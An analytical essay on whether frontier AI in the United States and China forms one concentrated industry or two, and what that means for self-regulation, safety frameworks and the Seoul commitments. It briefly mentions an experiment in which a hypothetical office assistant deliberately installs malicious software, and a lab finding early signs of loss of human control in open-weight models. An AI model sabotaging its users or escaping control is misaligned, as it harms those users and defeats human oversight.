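# Concentration and self-regulation in frontier AI, within and across the United States and China

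## Why the number of industries matters for self-regulation

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and those close behind them. Few companies lead in building these models, and nearly all of them are American or Chinese. Gul (2026) writes in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that the American frontier is largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while dozens of firms in China produce competitive models.

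Restraint on frontier AI companies comes partly from law and otherwise from self-regulation, meaning rules that firms in an industry set and uphold for themselves, alone or together. Scholars of regulation expect self-regulation to work better in industries with few firms, because those firms can monitor and pressure one another. Frontier AI has few leading firms, but they are split between two rival countries with different legal systems, and a company in San Francisco may have no practical way to monitor or pressure one in Beijing. If so, frontier AI is two industries for the purpose of self-regulation, and a commitment that firms keep in one country does not bind their competitors in the other.

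A developer is a company or laboratory that trains frontier models, such as DeepSeek. A bloc is the group of developers based in either the United States or China and subject to that country's law. Anthropic and Google belong to the American bloc, and Alibaba and Tencent belong to the Chinese bloc. Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada and NAVER in South Korea belong to neither. Concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of an industry's sales, computing power or capability, so an American frontier with three serious contenders is highly concentrated.

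Developers set out much of their self-regulation in published documents such as safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework is a developer's policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do if a model is too dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites Amazon's and NAVER's, among others. A system card accompanies a particular model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. Tencent published an 81-page system card for its Hy4 model, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026). Roughly, a system card gives some of the evidence on whether the developer kept the promises in its framework. Some developers also release the model itself as open weights, which means that anyone can download, run and alter its parameters, the numbers set by training. The developer cannot recall copies once they have been downloaded. Zhipu, a Chinese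 developer also known as Z.ai, released the weights of its GLM 5.3 in stages after security reviews.

*Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern AI models in use, defines self-regulation as a setting in which enforcement depends on reputation, contract and bilateral pressure, without government action. Its reference cases, all from the United States, include the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, and the voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023. In China, industry and the state are less clearly separated. Singer (2025) points out in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that a ministry guides the alliance behind the safety pledge that Chinese companies signed in December 2024.

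### What a small number of firms makes possible

*Designing Self- and Co-Regulation Initiatives* (McEntaggart, Etienne and Uddin, 2019), a review of about a hundred sources for the British government, draws on *Meta-Regulation and Self-Regulation* (Coglianese and Mendelson, 2010) to report that self-regulation tends to work best where firms are few, fairly alike and interconnected, and particularly where one firm's failure hurts them all. American and Chinese developers may be few, even taken together, but they are not especially alike (the Americans mostly keep their models proprietary, while China is a major force in open weights), and it is far from obvious that they are interconnected.

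*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, by King and Lenox, applies an older argument from the economist Mancur Olson to chemical companies. When many firms share a benefit such as a good public name, each does best by letting the others provide it. In a small group, one member may value the benefit so highly that it will contribute more than its share whatever the others do. King and Lenox's example is DuPont, which depended so heavily on the reputation of chemicals that joining a safety programme made sense even if its rivals did not. They acknowledge that tests of Olson's argument have produced conflicting results, so having few firms does not by itself guarantee self-regulation. It also depends on what firms can do to one another. They must be able to observe each other, somebody must notice a breach, and peers must be able to punish it. An accident at one firm must also damage the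 reputation of all, or its peers have no reason to act.

Borders hinder observation less than other parts of self-regulation, at least for products. Anyone can read a published system card, and a rival or an independent laboratory can run and test a model with open weights. Thorbecke mentions a Shanghai laboratory that tested five leading open-weight models and found early building blocks of a loss of human control. But outsiders cannot see what a developer does before release, such as skipping tests or running models only internally. American nuclear operators dealt with a similar problem through regular contact. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, they formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), where members discussed one another's safety records behind closed doors, praising high performers and shaming low ones. McEntaggart and colleagues consider INPO a success,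 but they report that some scholars doubt the secrecy contributed much.

Monitoring firms is of little use unless the rules are clear enough to show when a firm has broken them. Responsible Care, the programme that the main American chemical association created in 1989, listed more than a hundred management practices but set no pollution limits. Each company chose its own targets and graded its own progress once a year, so a company that lagged behind the others could still comply fully. King and Lenox warn that such a standard can act as a smoke screen, because it makes different firms look the same from outside.

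Safety frameworks have the same weakness insofar as each developer writes its own. A competitor in another country can still compare a developer's framework with its system card and look for gaps. But to agree that a gap counts as a breach, the two companies need a common standard and someone on the other side to ask. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) proposes measures that would help: joint evaluations, reviews of safety commitments and compliance records, and specialist contact points across borders for emergencies. Companies could do much of this without a common law, but they would need regular contact.

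Shared law and shared customers matter most for punishment, which was a weak point of self-regulation long before AI. Peers can embarrass a laggard, expel it, stop trading with it or report it to a regulator. The chemical association relied on embarrassment. When King and Lenox wrote, it had expelled no member for neglecting Responsible Care, and antitrust law limited the penalties competitors could impose on one another. King and Lenox followed toxic emissions at 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, weighting each chemical by toxicity and comparing each plant with others of its size and sector. They found no evidence that Responsible Care had sped up improvement among its members.

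INPO could also apply stronger pressure by going to the federal nuclear regulator. It twice gave the regulator its own assessment, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. That threat works only on firms that answer to the same regulator. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. American developers can hold one another to such a requirement and can complain to the government that set it, but it is hard to see how they could use it against Alibaba. Chinese officials have announced plans for legislation covering the whole life cycle of AI, which Alibaba would find just as hard to use against Google.

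Customers can sometimes punish AI companies that regulators cannot reach. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) predicts that frontier companies will rely heavily on their reputations to sell to corporate customers, especially in regulated industries. This pressure is uneven between the United States and China. Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access to their models in China, while Chinese models have become more popular with American companies, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). An American bank can therefore drop a Chinese model if its developer breaks a safety promise, but a Chinese bank has little or no business to withdraw from Anthropic. The American bank has less leverage if it runs downloaded weights on its own computers, because it may be paying the developer nothing.

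### Shared reputation, and where it stops

Shared reputation gives firms in an industry a motive to police each other. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King's 2008 study of the American chemical industry, treats an industry's reputation as a commons, like a fishery, that every firm draws on and any firm can damage. Firms share a reputation because customers, regulators and the public struggle to tell careful firms from careless ones, and so treat them alike.

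Barnett and King measured the effect in share prices, using a sample of 735 firms with chemical operations and 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000. For each accident, they calculated how far the share prices of uninvolved firms were, five days later, from what market-wide movements would predict. In the early years, an average accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3 per cent of their value. In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people. The average loss from later accidents was about 1.1 per cent before Responsible Care began and negligible afterwards.

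That is hard to reconcile with King and Lenox's finding on pollution. Barnett and King suggest that the programme mainly reassured people, through plant tours and contact with local officials, so that an accident at a member firm alarmed them less. They did not measure this outreach directly. If they are right, an industry can repair its reputation without becoming much cleaner, which is a reason to be cautious about any scheme that mainly produces published documents. They also found that non-members gained as much protection as members, so every firm had some incentive to stay out and still benefit. It remains unclear what held the programme together. Chemical companies buy a great deal from one another, and some scholars think large firms used this to discipline their suppliers, but Barnett and King knew of only a few anecdotes to support the idea.

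AI may have a commons of this sort. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) had 720 Americans read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human, that followed procedure or deliberately installed malicious software. Those who read about the sabotage thought worse of the assistant and of chatbot or human assistants in general. In a second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant had a name and participants judged AIs or humans in general, not just assistants. Blame still spread from the chatbot to other AIs, but it no longer spread from the human assistant to other humans. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, applies the idea to AI developers, listing the damage an AI Three Mile Island would do to the industry's collective reputation among the problems that distort how much care developers take.

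It is unclear whether blame would spread from a Chinese model to American ones, or from an American model to Chinese ones. Manoli and colleagues' experiments used a hypothetical assistant and did not test what happens when the AI comes from a rival country. Barnett and King argue that blame spreads when observers cannot tell firms apart, and nationality makes that easy to do. Some people in the United States already regard Beijing as the AI safety risk, as Thorbecke remarks. An accident at a Chinese developer might confirm their view without harming Google's reputation. Chinese observers could likewise take an accident at OpenAI as evidence that the United States is the risk.

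The older cases are also less international than they look, and some of what seems to be the effect of a shared reputation came from firms sharing a government. The Bhopal disaster happened in India, but the company was American, and the firms whose losses Barnett and King measured had chemical operations in the United States. INPO's founding chairman was talking about nuclear plants "anywhere in our country" when saying that "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee". One regulator licensed those operators and could refuse new plants to all of them. By 2008 it had approved none since Three Mile Island.

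### One market, one hazard, one rule-keeping group

People who ask whether frontier AI is one industry often conflate three other questions: whether developers compete in one market, whether they create a shared hazard, and whether they can hold one another to a rule.

Barnett and King place firms in the same industry when their products are close substitutes. By that test, the American and Chinese blocs partly overlap. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how cheaper Chinese open-weight models are weakening the commercial advantage of the big American laboratories. The overlap is in the United States and the other countries where Chinese developers seek users. It is much smaller in China, where Anthropic and OpenAI limit access.

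A hazard is shared when one developer's model can harm people anywhere, including those who aren't its customers. The clearest example would be a model that escaped human control. People in both countries accept that such hazards are shared. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, has said that AI systems able to improve themselves will require international cooperation, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that slowing development worldwide will require cooperation with China. Both sides also have their own interests at stake. In the same essay, Amodei wanted the United States to slow China's progress, partly by keeping its restrictions on advanced chips, and China's foreign ministry responded by complaining of fearmongering and confrontation. The Chinese government, which accuses the United States of seeking an AI monopoly, has its own reasons to prefer talk of cooperation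 to export controls. Acknowledging a shared hazard also requires little of either government. When Presidents Trump and Xi met at the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, the official Chinese account included one line on AI safety, and Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without offering details.

A rule-keeping group is a set of firms that can detect when one of them breaks a rule and penalize the offender. These need not be the same firms that compete in a market or share a hazard. American nuclear utilities mostly served their own regions and hardly competed for customers, yet the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) made them into an effective group because they shared a hazard and a regulator and had a place to meet.

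In frontier AI, the market may span much of the world and the hazard all of it, while developers may form two groups that can each discipline at most their own members. This would be worse for self-regulation than two wholly separate industries, which could each keep their rules without losing sales to the other. Developers that follow their own group's rules risk losing customers to rivals in the other group, whom they cannot punish, and their restraint does not protect anyone from what those rivals build.

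## Is frontier AI one concentrated industry or two?

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared shares of all the firms in an industry. A monopoly has an HHI of 1, and an industry of many small firms has one near 0. Squaring gives large firms disproportionate weight, so a firm with half of the industry adds 0.25, while one with a tenth adds 0.01. American antitrust agencies multiply the index by 10,000 and, under their 2023 merger guidelines, consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800 (an HHI of 0.18 before multiplying). Dividing 1 by the HHI gives the effective number of firms, which is the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same HHI.

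Suppose bloc A holds a share s of the combined industry and bloc B holds the rest, 1 − s. A firm with a share a of its own bloc then has a share s × a of the whole, and adds s² × a² to the pooled index. Summing over every firm in A gives s² × HHI(A). The same step for B gives the formula:

pooled HHI = s² × HHI(A) + (1 − s)² × HHI(B)

If the United States had four equal firms and China had nine, the American HHI would be 4 × (1/4)² = 0.25 and the Chinese HHI would be 9 × (1/9)² ≈ 0.11. The pooled HHI would depend on the American share of the combined industry.

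| American share (s) | Pooled HHI | Effective number of firms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 10.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.08 | 13.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 11.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.13 | 7.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.23 | 4.4 |

With an even split, the combined industry is less concentrated than either bloc alone, because every firm's share halves. Its effective number of firms is at most the sum of the two blocs' effective numbers, and it reaches that sum when all thirteen firms are the same size. At s = 0.7 the combined industry is more concentrated than the Chinese bloc, and above about s = 0.84 it passes the American threshold for high concentration. The result therefore depends heavily on s, and different ways of measuring size give very different values for it.

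### Revenue, use and computing power

Market shares are usually based on sales, which understate how much people use Chinese models. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), which draws on conversations at a large AI conference in Shanghai in July, reports that Chinese developers earn little at home from text models and general assistants, though customers do pay for video generation. Their growth comes from abroad. DeepSeek, which is now partly state-owned, has no conventional business model, and its valuation rests partly on the expectation that the state will support it. Measured by revenue, the industry would probably look mostly American.

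Private AI investment also favors the United States. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which puts it at roughly 23 times China's. If firms' shares followed investment, s would be about 0.96, and pooling the invented blocs above would give little more than four effective firms. Private investment is a rough proxy, because it covers far more than frontier developers and leaves out state money, which matters more in China.

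Usage counts suggest the opposite. By late November 2026, weekly calls to Chinese models were nine times those to foreign models, and Chinese models had led for 31 weeks in a row, according to Yicai's *DeepSeek刷新纪录！中国大模型周调用量是海外模型9倍* (2026). Taken at face value, these figures put s at about 0.1, and the invented blocs, combined, would equal nearly eleven effective firms.

The nine-to-one figure depends on the sample used, which the headline does not identify. Gul's examples from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose among many companies' models, suggest how such a lead can arise. Xiaomi, a phone and appliance maker, released its first model in 2025 and had nearly a fifth of all traffic within twelve months. Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a model in June 2026 and was in the top three by the end of that month. Customers of such a marketplace switch easily and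 care about price. Its figures leave out a bank that buys directly from Anthropic or a person chatting with OpenAI's app. Call volumes also give cheap and expensive requests the same weight. They are decent evidence that Chinese models have a large place in the open part of the market, but weak evidence that those models have nine-tenths of all use.

Measuring by computing power moves s back towards 1. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese technology news site, puts the computing power of one leading American laboratory at the equivalent of 1.8 million Nvidia B300 chips, more than 36 times DeepSeek's. If four American developers each had that much and nine Chinese developers each had as much as DeepSeek, the American share would be about 0.94. This understates China's share, since Alibaba runs a large cloud business and DeepSeek does not, but it is hard to find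 assumptions that make the two blocs equal. In May 2026, according to Fudan University, the American government approved purchases of Nvidia's H200, an older chip, by about ten Chinese companies, up to 75,000 each. Even if all ten bought the maximum, they would have about 750,000 H200s, less than half the number of newer chips that Huxiu attributes to a single American laboratory.

Chip counts don't reflect differences in quality, which widen the gap further. Practitioners told Graylin and colleagues that Huawei's AI chips are roughly two generations behind the leading international ones. Huawei makes up for this by linking up to 8,192 of them into one system. That helps with training but does much less to lower the cost of answering users' requests.

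### Ranking developers by their best model

Capability does not divide into market shares, so the HHI cannot measure its concentration directly. A simpler approach is to rank developers by their best model and count how many are close to the top. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models and combines the results into an Intelligence Index, publishes one of the most widely used rankings.

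In July 2026, American and Chinese developers were mixed together in Artificial Analysis's ranking, which, taken alone, suggested one small industry across two countries. Six developers had a model above 50 points: Anthropic (60), OpenAI (59), the Chinese developer Moonshot with its Kimi K3 (57), Elon Musk's AI company SpaceXAI (54), and Z.ai and Meta (51 each). Google, now one of the three American leaders, was not among the six.

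By 8 December three American developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had taken all of the first ten places, Huxiu reports, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was twelfth with 47. ifeng's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026), published three days earlier, gives Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro the same score, and Huxiu gives Z.ai's newest model 42. Below the leading three developers, however, nationality is a poor predictor of rank. In Huxiu's ranking only one model stood between the top ten and MiniMax-M4, so at most one other developer can have outranked MiniMax. Most of the remaining American developers, a group that includes SpaceXAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, were therefore level with MiniMax or behind it.

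Chinese developers did fall further behind in those five months, but much of the change came from a new version of the index. On 27 October Artificial Analysis replaced several tests and moved 60 per cent of the weight to tests with private questions or answers. Under the previous version, the best open-weight model, which was Chinese, was 3 points behind the leader. Under the new one, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind. New American models then widened the gap to 18 points by December. About nine of the 15 points added since the old index therefore came with the new tests, and six with new models.

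The significance of those nine points depends on what caused them. Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or not, and private questions remove that advantage. If this explains the nine points, the narrow gaps reported earlier in the year were understated, and the new index corrects them. The new tests may instead favour work that American developers have concentrated on. Some of the results support this explanation. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 34 per cent on a set of scientific research tasks where OpenAI's best model scored 63, but it led every other model on a test of work in a computer terminal. On a separate test of office work, Artificial Analysis placed it third, behind Anthropic and Meta, with a deficit smaller than the margin of error. The two explanations could both be true, and the scores alone are not enough to separate them.

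Chinese and American reports can also differ on the size of the performance gap because they rely on different tests. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence estimated the gap at 6 per cent in June 2026, after an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. In early October, the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 per cent. On the December index, the best Chinese score was 28 per cent below the best American one. None of these percentages is wrong, but they can't be compared across benchmarks because a percentage of a benchmark score has no fixed meaning.

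### How far behind, in months

The gap between American and Chinese models is easier to interpret in months than in points. The usual method is to find when an American model first reached a Chinese model's current score. For example, the research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale. It scored DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, at 144.6. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached about that level in late March, so DeepSeek was about eight months behind.

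Dividing the gap in points by the frontier's yearly gain gives another estimate. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released two weeks before the DeepSeek model, scored 154.0, which is 9.4 points higher. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since the release in September 2024 of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that rate, gaining 9.4 points again takes about eight months.

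The agreement is partly luck. In the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points. At the usual rate of progress, that would be a lag of seven months, but Epoch AI measured four. A big release can cause this mismatch by opening a wide gap in points when the level just below it is only a few months old. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's range for DeepSeek-V3.2 is 141.0 to 147.2, a spread equal to more than five months of progress.

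Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with the lag ranging from four to fourteen, according to Epoch. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated a similar lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April 2026. CAISI is hardly neutral, but Epoch's similar average makes its estimate more credible. Developers' own results are more favorable to Chinese models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, with Kimi K3 beating OpenAI's best model on 19 and Anthropic's on 12.

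The lag was probably at its shortest that July. Kimi K3 scored 57 on the version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index then in use, which put it about a month behind Claude Fable 5, which had scored 60 in mid-June. The lag has grown since. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible lag at up to nine months and pointed to chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. Six to nine months is a reasonable estimate for December 2026, though it relies as much on the longer record as on recent measurements. This estimate covers only released models, and developers in both countries also have models they haven't released.

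The gap may persist if models speed up the work of building their successors, because a developer with a better model and far more chips would benefit from both. Huxiu reports that Claude now leads 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development, up from under 1 per cent. But Chinese developers have caught up quickly before. MiniMax's new model scores 47 on the index, up from 19 for its previous model.

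### Is the Chinese side concentrated at all?

Analysts usually count nine leading Chinese developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. Comparing them with only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google makes the two countries' industries look more different in structure than they do when both sides have the same entry requirement. Gul also lists xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia as American model makers, and seven equal firms would have an HHI of 0.14, not far above the 0.11 of nine equal Chinese ones. The chart in Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M4* covers 18 developers, of which nine are American, eight Chinese and one French. The United States has at least as many companies that train large models as China, but three of them are well ahead of the other American ones.

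China has no such leading group, or at least no stable one. Z.ai topped a ranking for coding by AI agents in June, Moonshot came third in the world in July, and MiniMax caught up with Moonshot in December. The order also depends on the task. On one test of changes to real software projects, ifeng reports 33 per cent for MiniMax, 28 for Z.ai, 26 for Alibaba and 25 for Moonshot. On the terminal test, Moonshot beat MiniMax by 68 to 56. CAISI had already described a growing number of Chinese companies at the domestic frontier a year earlier, in its review of a Moonshot model from November 2025.

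Below the leading firms, the field is shrinking. Graylin and colleagues saw far fewer models at the conference in Shanghai than the year before, when there were more than a hundred, and they consider consolidation well advanced. This is compatible with what CAISI saw, because the weaker firms are giving up while the number of serious contenders grows.

Nine firms are least concentrated when their shares are equal, and actual use is probably unequal. Yicai's headlines in November had DeepSeek at the top of the call rankings for weeks. If DeepSeek held 40 per cent of the use of Chinese models and the other eight firms split the rest evenly, the Chinese HHI would be about 0.21, close to that of five equal firms and above the American threshold for high concentration. The index also treats firms as independent. Graylin and colleagues report that both central and local governments in China seek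 shares in AI start-ups, and a common owner could make nine developers behave like fewer.

So the Chinese side is moderately concentrated by number of firms and possibly highly concentrated by use, with much more turnover at the top than the American side. The turnover may matter more for self-regulation than the HHI, because peers can only watch and press a firm once they know it is in the industry. A pact among the usual nine firms at the start of 2025 would have missed Xiaomi and Meituan.

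### What joins the two blocs

Open weights are the most visible link between the two countries, since an American company can build on a released Chinese model without asking permission. Fudan University argues that developers worldwide increasingly prefer Chinese open models as a base for applications and modified versions, and that Chinese tools and cloud services may spread with them.

However, the models that spread this way are not China's best. At the end of October, the strongest models with released weights, from DeepSeek and Z.ai, scored 32 on the Intelligence Index. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, but Moonshot had not yet released its weights, and Artificial Analysis lists MiniMax-M4 as proprietary. DeepSeek now requires a committee's approval before it releases the weights of its stronger models, according to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026). An American firm that wants China's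 best models increasingly has to buy access from the developer, as it would from OpenAI.

Distillation transfers capability in the other direction, and it can cost a developer much less than developing the same capabilities independently. In 2026 the White House alleged "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" of this kind, mainly from China, in a memorandum that called for government agencies and AI companies to share intelligence about them. Anthropic has given similar warnings. Both have an interest in the accusation because it supports tighter controls. If it is largely true, some of the capability of China's frontier models comes from American ones, and the gap between the two countries' models depends partly on how well American companies guard theirs.

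American chips are probably the strongest technical link between the American and Chinese industries. Graylin and colleagues report that frontier training in China still relies largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Chinese developers use through partners abroad. Chinese-made chips are gaining market share and made up more than 41 per cent of shipments in China in 2025. Meituan trained its model entirely on them, but the model's top-three ranking on a price-sensitive marketplace does not necessarily mean that it is near the frontier in capability.

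Customers in third countries, and some in the United States, connect the blocs commercially. Foreign demand has become the main source of growth for Chinese developers and makes up a rising share of their revenue. Their selling point has been price. According to Artificial Analysis, three Chinese models in April 2026 offered intelligence comparable to the leading proprietary models at between a sixth and half of the price. By December that advantage had nearly gone for demanding work. Huxiu compares OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, which scored 57 at a cost of $1.01 per test task, with Z.ai's GLM-5.4, which scored 42 at $5.08. MiniMax-M4 cost $1.74 per task, which was still more than the stronger OpenAI model. A model with a low price per word can be expensive per task if it needs many more words to finish.

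The price reversal is bad for Chinese sales, but it is also evidence of a single market. OpenAI's cheaper models and China's best ones now compete for the same buyers, and a price cut by one side can take customers from the other within weeks.

### What keeps them apart

The American government has restricted exports of advanced chips to China for years, but in 2026 it allows some sales. Under rules from January, Nvidia can sell the H200 to approved Chinese buyers if the chips pass through the United States for testing and the government receives a share of the revenue. Months later, Nvidia had delivered none. President Trump said that China had chosen not to buy because it wanted to develop its own chips. Fudan University objects that this ignores the American conditions. It says that Chinese buyers fear tampering during the tests, and that accepting the terms would mean accepting American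 authority over China's supply chain. Both explanations can be right, since a government that wants its own chip industry has little reason to accept awkward terms. China's share of Nvidia's revenue has reportedly dropped from more than 20 per cent to around 5 per cent.

Whether the controls work is disputed. Supporters can point to the two-generation gap in chips and to the engineering time that Chinese developers spend adapting their models to domestic hardware. Critics reply that the controls should have prevented developers from adapting by training abroad and using more efficient methods, and that these adaptations will outlast the controls. Graylin and colleagues take a middle position, finding that the controls do hinder work at the frontier but that further tightening would achieve less and less. The gap in measured performance has widened since the summer, which makes the supporters'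 case somewhat stronger than it was in July. This evidence is not decisive, because much of the widening comes from a change of tests.

China proposed its own export barrier on 16 October 2026, when two ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's export control list, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that 14 would be prohibited from export and 26 restricted. The prohibitions would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. Companies could still export restricted technologies if they followed the rules.

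The draft's rules on models matter most for the links between the blocs. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but excludes access through an application programming interface (API), where the model stays on the developer's servers and customers send it requests. A Chinese developer could therefore keep selling API access to foreign customers but would need permission to install the model in another country. That would preserve the commercial link between the blocs but weaken the technical one. The controls would not necessarily stop open releases. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI, described them in the headline of its analysis as "not the end of open weight".

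Chinese officials present the draft as routine. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports the commerce ministry's position that the draft does not target any particular country, and the title of Chan (2026), *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, repeats the official description of the controls as necessary. Still, the draft resembles the American approach that Beijing criticises, and each government now claims a right to decide which parts of its AI industry may leave the country. In July, Chinese laboratory leaders had told Graylin and colleagues that they felt no official pressure to close their models, so either the policy developed quickly or the companies were not well informed about it.

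Home markets add to the separation. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models are mostly unavailable in China, so developers there compete mainly with one another. Chinese models are available in the United States but are at a disadvantage in government and other sensitive work. A state shareholding helps a Chinese developer at home but can hurt it abroad, and some Chinese start-ups resist official investment for that reason.

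### Which answer the evidence supports

The case for a single industry is strongest on use, price and technology. A software company in Brazil or Indonesia can choose between MiniMax and OpenAI on the same marketplace, compare their scores on the same tests and switch in an afternoon. Chinese developers train on American hardware and may learn from American models, while companies elsewhere build on Chinese weights. In July the top six developers were a mix of American and Chinese firms, with no clear ordering by country. If this is one industry, it is not especially concentrated by use. Combining the hypothetical blocs gives about eleven effective firms, whether nine-tenths of use is Chinese or use is evenly split. Theories in which self-regulation depends on a small group of firms would then predict less of it than the familiar picture of three American leaders suggests.

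The evidence on computing power, investment and law supports treating frontier AI as two industries. American and Chinese developers buy chips under different rules, raise money from different sources and answer to different governments, and neither side can compete for much of the other's domestic business. On these measures, the American industry is highly concentrated, with a few well-funded firms. China's has more contenders but far fewer resources, and its leading firm may change from one season to the next.

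Capability rankings have supported both answers within a single year. The December ranking also fits a third, in which the frontier is one concentrated American industry and the Chinese developers are close followers. Self-regulation would then be easier, since three firms under one government could agree on rules for the most dangerous models, but followers six to nine months behind will soon have comparable models. The July ranking also suggests that the gap may not be permanent.

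For self-regulation, frontier AI is better described as two industries. Most of the ties between the two countries give leverage to governments or customers and very little to developers. Washington can withhold chips, Beijing can withhold technology, and buyers in third countries can change suppliers. Chinese developers also need American chips much more than American developers need anything from China. But Anthropic could not use that dependence to punish a Chinese developer for breaking a safety promise, because it does not control the chips. It also could not threaten to cut off its own service, because it already withholds it.

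## The Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments

The main safety pledge that developers in both countries have signed is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, usually called the Seoul commitments. They came out of a series of AI summits that Britain began at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where China and other governments signed a declaration. For the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments approached companies directly. Singer describes the governments' aim as an informal industry consensus on preventing catastrophic harm, at a time when Washington and Beijing had agreed on very little.

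### What the companies promised

The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) commits each company to publishing a safety framework on severe risks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. This duty is the easiest to check and appears before the document's eight numbered paragraphs.

The company must assess a model's risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explains how it chose them and gives specific examples. It also explains which safeguards will keep the risk below the thresholds, such as changing the model's behaviour or securing its weights. If no safeguard is enough, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

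Suppose a developer sets its threshold at a model that could guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. If a new model can do this in tests, the developer adds safeguards and tests again. If the model still gives dangerous help, the developer has to stop work on it and keep it from the public. The second round is harder to pass for a company that plans to release open weights, because anyone who downloads the model can try to remove the safeguards.

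The commitments are voluntary, each company chooses its own thresholds, and there is no inspector and no penalty. Companies can keep details private if publishing them would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, and they can change their approach if they publicly explain why. But an outsider can check whether a company has published a framework and whether it contains thresholds and a promise to stop. Companies also have guidance on what to write. For example, *Emerging practices in frontier AI safety frameworks*, a paper by Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson from Britain's AI Security Institute, covers risk assessment, mitigation and governance.

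### Who signed and who stayed out

Sixteen companies signed the commitments in May 2024, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Zhipu (Z.ai) was the only Chinese one. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, spoke of a "crucial responsibility of ensuring AI safety" in the UK government's press release announcing the pledge, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, the British government added four companies: the Chinese start-ups MiniMax and 01.AI, and the American companies Magic and NVIDIA. Chinese companies went from one of sixteen signatories to three of twenty, which MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, called a significant increase in Chinese representation.

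Of the nine developers that analysts usually count as China's leaders, only Z.ai and MiniMax have signed. Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot, StepFun and Tencent were missing from both lists. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute grades nine developers worldwide, still listed Alibaba and DeepSeek as non-signatories in July 2026.

All three Chinese signatories were start-ups, but MLex names two large companies, Alibaba and Tencent, as investors in both Zhipu and MiniMax. Neither investor had itself made the signatories' promise to hold back dangerous models.

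### Whether the three have published a framework

None of the three Chinese signatories met the Paris deadline. In about March 2025, METR, an American organisation that evaluates frontier models, listed all three among the companies without a framework in its *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In October, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the commitments and that compliance was patchy worldwide. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a later review, counted twelve published frameworks, none of them Chinese.

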